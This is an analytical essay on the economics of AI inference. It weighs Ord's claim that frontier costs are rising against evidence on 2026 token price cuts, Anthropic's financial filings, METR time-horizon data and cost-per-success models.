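Denain's other main reply is that a high price doesn't last. Suppose the first AI that can perfectly copy the web interface for a complex economic model costs $50,000 to run for that job. In February, Denain gave a range of 5- to 10-fold for the yearly fall in cost. At the fast end, the job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. At the slow end, it would still cost $2,000 after two years. At the thirteenfold rate that Epoch AI measured later in 2026, it would cost $296 after two years, the same figure Roodman and Bye use when they apply that rate to a $50,000 car.

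Several kinds of progress could produce such a fall. Developers train smaller models on the outputs of stronger ones (distillation), find ways to run the same model with less computation, and buy better chips. They also teach models to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

Epoch AI published the argument with several concessions. The decline in costs may slow. Below a certain size, a model may never be good at long, varied work, however its developer trains it. Heavily distilled models seem to fail more easily on unfamiliar tasks, and benchmarks tend to overstate their abilities. These concessions matter for Denain's example, since copying a complicated interface perfectly is a long project.

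Ruiloba Portilla offers some evidence that a small model can't always make up for its size by thinking longer. OpenAI released two open-weight models on the same day, one trained with nine times as much computation as the other. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as many points from each extra token. The smaller model gained more on another test, tau2-bench, but the larger model tended to have the advantage on harder benchmarks.

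The same analysis estimated how many more tokens a model needs to make up for less training. On GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP reached with 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla describes this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25, but the token counts give a factor of about 14. Either way, the developer saves 90% of the training computation, while users pay for many more tokens to get the same score.

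Even if Denain's rates hold, they don't refute Ord, because Denain describes the cost of a fixed level of performance and Ord describes the cost at the frontier. By the time the interface job costs $500, the best model will be doing something harder, which may also cost $50,000. High costs can therefore be permanent at the frontier even though they are temporary for each capability. A buyer with $500 would wait two years for the original job if costs fell tenfold a year, and almost three if they fell fivefold. The length of that wait is still in dispute, as is how much the first buyers can do with the capability in the meantime.

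### What newer models gain from extra inference

The best evidence from 2026 comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), which tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. The study gave each model far more tokens than evaluators normally allow and let it submit many answers. The table shows the average gain on five of the benchmarks from raising the usual token limit.

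| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Higher limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (clinical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

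The gains from using more tokens vary greatly by benchmark. Using more than 600 times as many tokens barely improved scores on HealthBench. Using ten times as many raised FrontierMath scores by nearly 12 points on average, though that average comes from only 12 problems and the gains differed widely between models. The software results are less informative because the limits less than doubled. On a separate set of hacking challenges, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. Laws that classify models by training computation would miss gains like these, a concern that GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* also raises.

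Some of the gains depended on feedback that customers may not have. In half the runs on the five benchmarks in the table, the researchers told the model how well each answer had done. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Programmers can often get similar feedback by running tests on their code, but someone asking an open scientific question usually can't.

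McFadyen and colleagues then looked at how newer models had improved. On all six benchmarks in this part of the study, newer models solved a larger share of the tasks, and on five they solved them more reliably. They used fewer tokens per solved task on only four. The exceptions were FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the same two benchmarks where a higher limit had helped most. This suggests that reasoning may not get steadily shorter and so reduce the cost, at least on the hardest intellectual problems.

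This is also a problem for Ord's argument. If longer reasoning explained nearly all recent progress, newer models would do little better than older ones with the same number of tokens, but they generally do much better. Using different data, Ruiloba Portilla found that scores at a given token count rose from one half-year to the next. The number of tokens a model could usefully use also grew, while the gain per extra token showed no consistent trend. Newer models seem to get more from the same number of tokens and also benefit from using more of them, so the 63–92% shares in Ord's comparison of two Claude models don't carry over to progress since then.

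### The forecast of a slowdown

Replying to a reader in 2026, Ord predicted perhaps a slight slowdown that year and an appreciable one from 2027. Ord thought developers could still increase RL about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and perhaps tenfold again after that, at much greater expense. Beyond that point, longer reasoning would run into limits on what customers could afford and developers could supply. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord suggested that developers would return to pre-training for whatever further gains it offered, and that progress would come from a mixture of pre-training, RL and inference.

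That return seems to have come quickly, and it has been more productive than Ord implied. OpenAI published the pre-training loss of 13 of its models, measured on internal code it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. An online commentator, gw (2026), suggested in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, Ord was right about the stall but wrong to treat it as a lasting limit.

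A lower loss doesn't mean a cheaper model, though. OpenAI may have spent far more on training to achieve it, and if the new models are larger, each token takes more computation to produce. The data weaken the claim that developers have to rely on ever longer reasoning, but they don't show what the new models cost to run.

Progress at Anthropic hasn't slowed either. METR, an independent evaluation group, drew on the company's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI helping with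 the research and saw no bottleneck that would stop it continuing.

Another reading is more favorable to Ord. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist noted that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate doubled in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic was getting the same benefit from large-scale RL a year later, which would make RL the cause of both accelerations, as Ord's argument suggests. But OpenAI's progress continued at the faster rate after 2024, which would be unexpected if the gains from RL ran out quickly.

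None of this tests the main forecast, which begins in 2027. Capability scores may also be the wrong test. Ord warned that scores on a benchmark run without regard to cost could keep rising because of extra inference spending, even as the results became too expensive for most buyers. The kind of slowdown Ord has in mind would appear first in what a model can do for a fixed amount of money per task.

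## The view that today's prices do not show the real cost

Some people think AI prices are too low to show what AI really costs, though Roodman and Ord both treat them as a reasonable guide. They say that investors cover developers' losses, rivals undercut one another to win customers, and free open-weight models limit what anyone can charge. They expect prices to rise when investors want their money back. *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, as saying that developers could absorb the costs only while venture capital kept flowing, and would otherwise have to pass them on.

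Until recently, outsiders could only guess at those costs. Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, ahead of selling shares to the public. The accounts suggest that subsidy explains only a small part of the fall in its prices. There is less evidence about OpenAI, which cut its prices the most.

### Shortage in spring, price cuts from July

Events in the spring seemed to support the pessimists. Some companies ranked their staff by how many tokens they used, a practice called "tokenmaxxing", and developers ran short of computing capacity. In April, Anthropic stopped covering the use of OpenClaw, an outside agent program, under its flat monthly subscriptions and began billing it by the token. List prices stayed the same, but heavy users now had to pay for what they used. Roytburg reports that Amazon and Meta had shut down their token leaderboards by May.

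List prices then fell sharply. The table shows the main entries from the timeline in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026). Cached input is text that the model has already processed and the provider has stored, such as the earlier part of a long conversation.

| Date in 2026 | Model | New input, per million tokens | Output | Cached input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 | $0.50 |
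| June 26 | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.00 | $6.00 | $0.10 |
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Luna, after the cut | $0.20 | $1.20 | $0.02 |
| August 21 | GPT-5.6 Sol, three-month discount | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.40 |
| September 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $0.25 |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $50.00 | $1.00 |
| September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.20 |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 |
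| September 29 | GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.10 |

The output price of OpenAI's small model fell twelvefold in three months. Prices near the frontier fell quickly too. Woolf found GPT-6.1 Sol comparable to Astra, which had come out 26 days earlier at five times the price for both input and output. That is one programmer's judgement, but if it is right, OpenAI undercut its own best model within a month. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since succeeded the two $50 models, so the table is only a rough guide to what the best models cost now.

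### What firms actually paid

Few firms pay the list price on every token, so analysts also track the average price paid. Ramp's figure, which covers American businesses' spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, fell 41% from March to September. By late October it was 48% below a February peak of $1.22 per million tokens, according to *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026). Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*, which also includes open-weight models, fell 54%, from $2.07 in late May to less than a dollar.

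These averages can fall even when nobody cuts a price. Chris Clark of OpenRouter told Phillips that agents were pulling them down because so much of their input is cached. At Fable 5.1's prices, a million tokens of chat, with 700,000 of new input and 300,000 of output, costs $22. A million tokens from an agent might be 970,000 of cached input, 20,000 of new input and 10,000 of output, which costs 94 cents. A firm that moved from chat to agents would then see its average price fall 23-fold with no change in list prices, but its bill could still go up if it used far more tokens.

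The price of cached text therefore has a large effect on the cost of running an agent. Fable 5.1 launched with the same input and output prices as Fable 5, but its cached price was 25 cents instead of $1. Woolf puts cached text at 96–99% of an agent's token spending, and estimates that the cut made the model 70–75% cheaper to use. If cached text is instead 96–99% of the tokens, the saving is smaller, and in the example above it is 44%, from $1.67 to 94 cents.

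Customers were also moving to cheaper models, but this explains only part of the fall in average prices. From August 1 to early September, the average price fell 38% for OpenAI, to 48 cents, and 22% for Anthropic, to 90 cents. Frontier models' share of usage on Ramp's platform fell from about 53% in early August to 45% in September. Even if every other token had been free, that shift would have lowered the average price by only 15%. The rest must have come from price cuts, more caching, or customers choosing cheaper models within each group.

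### Token prices and chip rents

Most AI companies rent at least some of their chips. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reported on November 30 that chip rents had risen during the year while token prices fell. For example, the chip-rental company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chip models by 17–21% from October 1 (Scott 2026, in *Nebius Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*). Those are one firm's rates for customers without a long contract, and the market may already be turning. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus in recent weeks.

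Phillips concluded that the industry's costs were above what it could charge, and that the gap was growing. The two price trends can't establish that, because rent is a price per hour and customers pay per token. Suppose a chip rents for $4.00 an hour and produces 8 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost 50 cents. If the rent rises 20% to $4.80 and better software doubles the output to 16 million tokens, the cost falls to 30 cents. The 20% saving that OpenAI reported from one rewrite of its low-level code would by itself cancel a 20% rise in rent.

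Contract length also strongly affects what developers pay. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) reports in *Adding It Up* that data-center companies earn about $40 million per megawatt of capacity per year on contracts of three to six months, but between $9.7 million and $18.7 million on five-year contracts. A developer that underestimates demand and has to rent extra capacity at short notice can pay two to four times the long-term rate. High short-term rents show that chips are scarce now, but they overstate the cost of running a model on capacity booked years ahead.

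### Why use can surge while spending slows

Optimists answer worries about falling prices with an idea from the 19th-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who studied the British coal industry. When something becomes more efficient and so cheaper to use, people may use much more of it. In the strong form of the Jevons effect, use grows so much that total spending rises.

Whether spending rises depends on how much use grows compared with how far the price falls:

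growth in use needed to keep spending level = 1 ÷ (1 − price fall) − 1

The average price of a token fell 39% from October to November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Use had to grow 64% to keep spending level. It grew 79%, so spending rose 8%. If use had grown by 50%, still a very high rate for one month, spending would have fallen by about 8%.

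November was therefore a weak case of the effect, and Ramp's customers showed none in August and September, when their token use kept growing but their spending stayed flat. Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian told Phillips that the firms using AI most were slowing their spending fastest. This matters to developers because the top 1% of spenders on Ramp's platform account for about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses there, and in August those firms cut spending per employee by nearly 10%. Spending has slowed partly because cheaper models are now good enough for much of the work. According to a headline in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (Martindale, 2026), mid-tier models have 90% of a flagship's capability at a sixth of the cost. A firm that switched completely would have to use six times as many tokens to spend as much as before.

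None of these figures shows how much the lower prices increased use. Agents improved over the same months, so firms would probably have used more of them even at the old prices.

### Losing money on profitable tokens

A company that loses money overall may still charge more for each token than the token costs to produce. The table compares two invented companies that each sell 2,000 trillion tokens a year at $5 per million. The first spends $2 on computation for each million tokens, and the second spends $6.

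| | Running cost of $2 per million | Running cost of $6 per million |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Running the model | $4 billion | $12 billion |
| Training, research and staff | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| Result | $2 billion loss | $10 billion loss |
| Result if sales double | $4 billion profit | $12 billion loss |

Both companies depend on investors. The first has a gross margin of 60%, meaning that 60% of its revenue is left after it pays to run the model. It loses money because its sales don't yet cover its training and research, and it can fix that by growing. It could also break even by raising its price 20%, if no customers left. The second company sells tokens for less than it costs to run the model, so it loses more with every sale and would have to double its price to break even.

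Anthropic looks much more like the first. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company had revenue of $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026. Even if all that computing went into serving customers, it cost only 48 cents per dollar of revenue. If some of it went into training, serving customers cost even less. Two quarters earlier, revenue had covered only about two thirds of the computing bill.

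Other estimates of the margin vary, probably because they count different costs. PitchBook (2026) put Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin at about 44% before the company published its accounts, while Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* puts it at 85%. The higher figure would mean a running cost of about $1.7 billion for the quarter. That would be consistent with Tully's numbers if the other $3.9 billion of computing went into training, research and free use, though this split is a guess. On any of these figures, Anthropic's average price per token covered the cost of running the model.

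Averages can hide losses on particular customers, most likely those with flat-fee subscriptions. Lighter users, or investors, subsidize someone who pays $100 a month and uses $300 worth of computation. Anthropic's decision about OpenClaw in April suggests that the company had too many such customers.

### Anthropic's loss in the third quarter

In the third quarter, Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, even though revenue rose to $17 billion (Nolan 2026, in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The company mainly blamed computing capacity bought on short-term contracts, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its long-term deals. It also took a $2 billion noncash charge for a program that matches employees' charitable donations, without which it would have made an operating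 profit of about $1.4 billion.

The much larger net loss of $23.3 billion has almost no bearing on the price of tokens. Most of it was an accounting charge, recorded because notes that investors can convert into Anthropic shares had become more valuable.

Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million, or roughly 3%, off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 22% fall in Ramp's average price for Anthropic. Anthropic counted price reductions on new model versions and discounts in its contracts, while Ramp's average also falls when customers cache more text or choose cheaper models. The cuts on Opus 5.5 also applied for only the last nine days of the third quarter, so the fourth quarter will be a better test of what the price war costs.

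Anthropic's future costs are a bigger worry than its current losses. It has promised to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion in the next 12 months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Its revenue is running at $68 billion a year. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, cites Tully's finding that Anthropic can't cancel about 70% of the value of its main computing contracts, while its customers can leave whenever they like. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, says the company can easily pay if its revenue keeps growing exponentially, but may struggle if demand for its products is close to saturation.

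### Competition and efficiency as explanations

OpenAI and Anthropic had good reasons to cut prices even without a subsidy. They released competing models on the same day in September, and customers can switch between them by changing one setting. OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost shows that without the July cut, Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. Only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp's platform use open-weight or Chinese models, but the threat that customers will switch can hold prices down even if few do.

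Competition can force a large price cut without making the seller lose money on each token. If a model sells for $10 and costs $1.50 to run, its margin is 85%, and an 80% cut to $2 would still cover the running cost. With a margin of 52%, the running cost would be $4.80, and the same cut would put the price far below that. Luna's margin before the cut isn't public, so the size of the cut doesn't show whether OpenAI now sells it at a loss.

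Some costs have fallen. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 "requires less compute to serve than Opus 5" and that the price reflected this. Woolf estimates that Opus 5.5 costs 40–60% less to use than its predecessor.

The price of open-weight models on independent hosts would be a better check on running costs, because a host that downloads a model hasn't paid to develop it and only has to recover the cost of chips, power and staff. When several hosts offer the same model, competition should push the price close to that cost, although a new host may sell at a loss to attract customers. DeepSeek's own prices are weaker evidence. In April 2026 it charged 28 cents per million output tokens for V4 Flash, a small model, but DeepSeek develops its own models and is competing in a Chinese price war that Roytburg calls brutal. GPT-6 Luna's output price of 50 cents is at least higher than DeepSeek's.

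### How much of the fall subsidy could explain

A subsidy can explain falling prices only if it grows. If developers had always charged half of their full costs, prices would have been too low every year but would have fallen exactly as fast as costs. Anthropic's accounts show no large increase in subsidy. Its revenue rose from two thirds of its computing bill in late 2025 to twice that bill by the second quarter of 2026. The third quarter was worse, but a price increase of about 3% would have eliminated the operating loss if sales had not fallen. That is far less than the 69% increase needed to reverse the 41% fall in Ramp's average price.

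The cash that Anthropic has used up gives another rough limit on how far investors could have subsidized its prices. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it had used about $10 billion of investors' money in its whole history. Tully's narrower count of cash and short-term investments, $122 billion, would make it $19 billion. If all of that money had gone into lowering prices in the first half of 2026, when revenue was $16.3 billion, customers would have paid between 1.6 and 2.2 times as much without it. That assumption is unrealistic, since the company took in more cash than it spent in those months. The limit also leaves out employees' pay in shares, which costs investors something too.

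Even a large and growing subsidy would account for little of the long-run decline. In Roodman's figures, prices fall thirteenfold a year for three years. If sellers covered all their costs at the start of that period and only half at the end, the underlying cost would still have fallen more than tenfold a year. But if the subsidy grew by the same amount over six months, it could explain all of a 41% price fall, so short-run price movements are much weaker evidence of technical progress.

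Today's prices may still be below cost, because this evidence has two gaps. PitchBook notes that OpenAI filed confidentially for its own share sale in June, so outsiders can't use the filing to check whether its cheapest tokens cover their costs. The companies that build data centers may also be subsidizing prices. Cape Fear Advisors puts the cost of building a megawatt of capacity, spread over five years, at $8.6–11.4 million a year. The cheapest five-year contract in its comparison pays $9.7 million, which may not cover construction, let alone power and staff. Morgan Stanley has warned that up to $300 billion of bonds behind such projects could be vulnerable if token prices stay low.

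### If money tightens

As of November 2026, investors were still willing to pay. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered about 801 million new shares at $70–78 each, which would raise $56–63 billion. In *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, Forrester predicts that public shareholders will make the company choose between doing research at a loss and improving its financial results. It advises buyers to avoid long contracts and work out how exposed they are to higher usage costs.

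But a shortage of money wouldn't necessarily raise token prices right away. A developer that has to pay for its chips whether or not it uses them gains from selling spare capacity at almost any price above the cost of power. If demand disappoints, token prices could fall further at first, then rise once some companies have failed and the survivors have stopped adding chips. Developers would probably cut back free services and generous subscriptions first, since they can tighten usage limits without changing their list prices, as Anthropic did in April.

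If investors withdrew, the price of new capabilities could rise sharply, because developers of the best models would have to recover the cost of training from customers or stop training. The price of existing capabilities would be limited by the cost of renting chips. An open-weight model that has already been released stays available even if its developer goes bankrupt, and any host with chips can keep selling access to it for little more than the running cost.

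## Are AI agents getting dearer relative to human workers?

Even if investors cover part of the price, a buyer can compare what an agent costs today with what a person would charge for the same work. The cost ratio is the cost of a model's computation for a task divided by what a person would be paid to do it. Ord thinks this ratio has been rising at the frontier as agents take on longer tasks. A 2026 reply to Ord on LessWrong, which also uses data from METR, estimated the ratio at about 3% and found no upward trend. The reply has the better method, but its estimate leaves out much of what a finished job costs.

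### What a time horizon measures

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. They measured length by how long skilled people took. People and models attempted 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, which ranged from a few seconds to 30 hours of human work. For each model, they then fitted a curve:

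chance of success = σ(β × (log horizon − log task length))

The function σ is S-shaped and equals 50% when the task is as long as the horizon. The number β sets how steeply the chance of success falls on longer tasks. GPT-2's horizon was two seconds and o3's was 110 minutes. Every task affects the fit, so a model with a two-hour horizon can raise that horizon by solving more eight-hour tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a later version with 228 tasks.

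A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. In a METR post (2026), one of the paper's main authors corrected the misreading that it means the model can work alone for that long. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. The "hours" in the dispute over hourly cost are therefore hours of human work.

When Ord asked METR for its cost data, METR explained that its total spending can't show how cheaply a model could have succeeded. METR wanted to know the best each model could do, so it let the models keep working until more tokens stopped helping. If an agent could have reached its full horizon on $5 a task and METR allowed it $50, the extra $45 would reflect METR's caution, not what the agent needed.

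### Lines of constant hourly cost

Ord worked instead from a chart that METR had published with its evaluation of GPT-5. The horizontal axis shows the money available for each task, and the vertical axis shows the time horizon a model reaches with it, both on logarithmic scales. Doubling both the budget and the horizon leaves the hourly cost unchanged, so all points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. Lines further to the left represent lower hourly costs. The line for human engineers represents $120 an hour.

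An agent's curve rises steeply at first and then flattens. Ord found the constant-cost line that just touched each curve and called the point of contact the sweet spot, because the model's hourly cost is lowest there. Ord also marked a saturation point, where the slope has fallen to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot. From there, 10% more money buys only a 1% longer horizon. An invented model shows how the calculation works:

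| Budget per task | Time horizon | Hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 10 minutes | $3 |
| $2 | 1 hour | $2 |
| $20 | 2 hours | $10 |
| $200 | 2.5 hours | $80 |

Of these four budgets, $2 is the sweet spot. The saturation point is somewhere above $20, because the last tenfold increase in budget adds only half an hour.

On METR's chart, costs at the models' sweet spots ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3. The models cost far more near their limits. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour where its final plateau began, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, almost three times the engineer's rate. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour at a horizon of 45 minutes and $120 at two hours. Its budget per task therefore rose from about $10 to $240, an increase of about 25 times for a horizon less than three times as long.

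Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. Ord called this "moderate evidence" that hourly costs at the frontier were rising exponentially, and concluded that practical use would fall further behind METR's trend.

Ord acknowledged several weaknesses. The chart covered few models, and some of them submitted answers only when the budget had almost run out, which distorted the ends of their curves. Ord hadn't plotted hourly cost against release date or calculated a trend line. Most seriously, METR's page suggested that the prices for OpenAI's reasoning models were estimates based on o1, an especially expensive model. The correct prices might be several times lower. The upward trend depends largely on o3 and GPT-5, so correcting their prices could remove most of it. A later METR chart that counts tokens instead of dollars shows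 a smaller gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the rest, which also suggests that the dollar estimates were too high.

Epoch AI objected that all the models in Ord's analysis were state of the art when they came out, so the analysis leaves out later price falls. Like Denain's other points about falling prices, this objection is about how long a high price lasts, not what the newest model costs when it comes out.

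### What agents spent on tasks they solved

The LessWrong reply used METR's records of individual runs. For each model, it took the solved tasks whose length was between 0.79 and 1.29 times the model's time horizon, estimated the cost of the computation, and divided that by the human cost of the same task. The ratio was roughly 3% for current frontier models, and it hadn't risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours. If an engineer costs $120 an hour, a model at that ratio costs about $3.60 for each hour of human work it replaces.

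The author also asked how fast progress would look to a buyer who would pay no more than a set fraction of the human cost. For each task length, the calculation multiplies the chance that the model solves the task by the chance that a solved task costs less than this cap. If those chances are 60% and 85%, the model has a 51% chance of solving the task under the cap. The model's affordable horizon is the longest task length for which this combined chance is at least 50%.

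Since 2024, AI agents' horizons, the length of tasks they can complete, have doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether spending was uncapped or capped at a quarter or even 1/32 of human cost. METR's own figures show horizons growing about sixfold in the nine months after its first paper, or doubling every three and a half months. If human work costs $120 an hour, the tightest cap allows $3.75 of computation for each hour of that work. Tight caps shorten the horizon somewhat and rule out some models altogether. But the trend barely slowed under a fixed cap, which suggests that progress did not depend on spending an ever larger share of the human wage.

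### A budget cap is more than the agent spends

GPT-5 shows why the two analyses disagree. It solved tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but on Ord's method it needs a budget of more than $10 a task to reach a horizon in that range. In METR's chart, a run counts as a failure if the agent hasn't finished when its budget runs out. A higher budget therefore lets the agent finish tasks of four hours or more, and those successes raise the fitted horizon. Ord's method then divides a budget big enough for a four-hour task by a horizon of about 1.6 hours.

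Suppose an agent spends $1 on every one-hour task it solves and $10 on every four-hour task it solves. Raising the spending cap per task from $1 to $10 lets it solve some of the four-hour tasks, which might move the fitted horizon from one hour to two. Dividing the $10 cap by the two-hour horizon gives $5 an hour, but the agent spends only $1 an hour on the short tasks it solves and $2.50 an hour on the long ones.

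The LessWrong author calculated hourly costs both ways for a range of models. Dividing the budget by the horizon overstated the median cost of solved tasks by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model. An error that varies this much could easily create a false trend.

The $10 cap still matters because a failed run may use all of it. If GPT-5 solves half its attempts at $1.29 each and spends the full $10 on every failure, each solved task costs $11.29. Even under this harsh assumption, computation for a task that takes an engineer an hour and a half costs about 6% of the engineer's $180 wage.

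### Weaknesses in the reply

The 3% figure covers only successes, and a model may succeed mainly on the cheap tasks of a given length. When the LessWrong author included failures, the ratios rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, which are expensive to run even when they fail. The ratios changed little for most other models, and there was still no upward trend. The ratios also stayed well below 1 at the 80% horizon, where this bias matters less because a model solves most of the tasks it attempts.

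The prices are rough too. Most runs had only a total token count on record, so the author multiplied that count by the simple average of the model's input and output prices on OpenRouter. OpenRouter charged twice as much as Anthropic for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A simple average would also be too high for an agent that mostly rereads cached text. The author found the approximation reasonable on the few tasks with exact recorded costs. Both errors would make agents look more expensive than they are, so they would help Ord's case only if they were much larger for older models.

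A bigger problem for the trend is that METR ran the models in different scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps. If newer scaffolds waste fewer tokens, they could hide a rise in the ratio that would appear if every model used the same scaffold. The LessWrong author thinks scaffolds would have to change costs manyfold to have a noticeable effect, which is plausible but untested.

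The human cost may be the least certain part of the ratio. METR's workers usually didn't know the code before starting a task. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers on some of METR's own software fixes. Measured against a maintainer paid the same wage, a ratio of 3% becomes 15% to 54%. That correction would apply to both old and new models, so it weakens the claim that agents are very cheap much more than the claim that they aren't getting more expensive.

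Neither analysis covers work lasting weeks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and by May 2026 some models were close to that limit.

### Larger tasks and rising ratios

Ryan Greenblatt's distinction between larger tasks and a rising cost ratio, which the discussion of inference scaling introduced, explains how both sides can point to growing bills. Take a model that does one-hour tasks for $4 of computation, or 3.3% of an engineer's $120. Its successor does eight-hour tasks, for which an engineer would charge $960:

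- If the successor spends $32 on each task, the bill is eight times as large and the cost ratio is still 3.3%.
- If the successor spends $480 on each task, the bill is 120 times as large and the cost ratio is 50%.

If the ratio of the agent's cost to the engineer's doubled once more, the agent would no longer be cheaper. Longer reasoning, which Ord considers the main source of recent gains, can raise the agent's cost in either way.

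A low ratio also means that buyers have room to spend more on computation. If computation costs 3% of the wage, a buyer could spend about 30 times as much per task before reaching the human price, and some of that money would buy better results. The LessWrong author argues that such spending would come on top of METR's trend and so bring new capabilities sooner. Ord's flattening curves suggest that the extra gain could be small for many models. It could also happen only once, since a buyer at a ratio of 1 is already spending as much as a human would cost. Some buyers would spend even more than that in work where speed or secrecy is worth paying for.

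### Failed attempts and human checking

A firm that hires an agent also pays for its failures. METR (2026), in a July review of ways to measure agents, sets out the cost-of-pass measure of Erol and colleagues:

cost per success = cost of one attempt ÷ chance of success

The formula assumes that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success, and that someone can tell when an attempt has worked. A test suite can sometimes check software at almost no cost. Much other work has to be checked by a person, and according to METR's review, another benchmark, GDPval, adds the cost of expert review and of redoing bad work.

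The table applies these costs to a hypothetical two-hour task. An engineer costs $120 an hour, or $240 for the task. One attempt by the agent costs $7.20, which is 3% of the engineer's wage, and half of its attempts succeed.

| What the firm pays for | Average cost | Share of the wage |
|---|---|---|
| Computation for one successful attempt | $7.20 | 3% |
| Computation for all attempts until one succeeds | $14.40 | 6% |
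| The same, with a 20-minute check of each attempt | $94.40 | 39% |
| One attempt, a 20-minute check, and an engineer to redo it if it failed | $167.20 | 70% |
| Attempts until one succeeds, with a one-hour check of each | $254.40 | 106% |

The agent's computation costs the same per attempt in every row, but in the last row, using the agent costs more than hiring the engineer to do the whole task. Halving the price of computation would lower the total cost in the third row by less than 8%, while a more reliable agent or a faster check would save much more. So even if Ord is wrong about the cost of computation, he could still be right that useful automation will fall behind METR's time horizons.

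*Agent Economics* (Stakenborg, 2026) presents a more pessimistic model centred on failed attempts. In the model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a five-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a ten-hour one, and the chance halves with every further five hours. The agent's costs are computation, at about $18 for the first hour of work and slightly more per hour on longer tasks, and a small charge for oversight. A person costs $150 an hour. An eight-hour task then costs $597 with the agent and $1,200 with the person, while a 16-hour task costs $3,286 with the agent and $2,400 with the person. A 40-hour task takes the agent 256 attempts on average and costs about $243,000, compared with $6,000 for the person.

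The 40-hour result depends almost entirely on the assumption that attempts are independent, with a chance of success that shrinks exponentially with task length. METR's data don't fit that assumption well. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so retrying only helps on the mixed tasks. A firm that learned to recognise each kind of task could avoid most of the wasted attempts, though it would still need people for the tasks that always fail.

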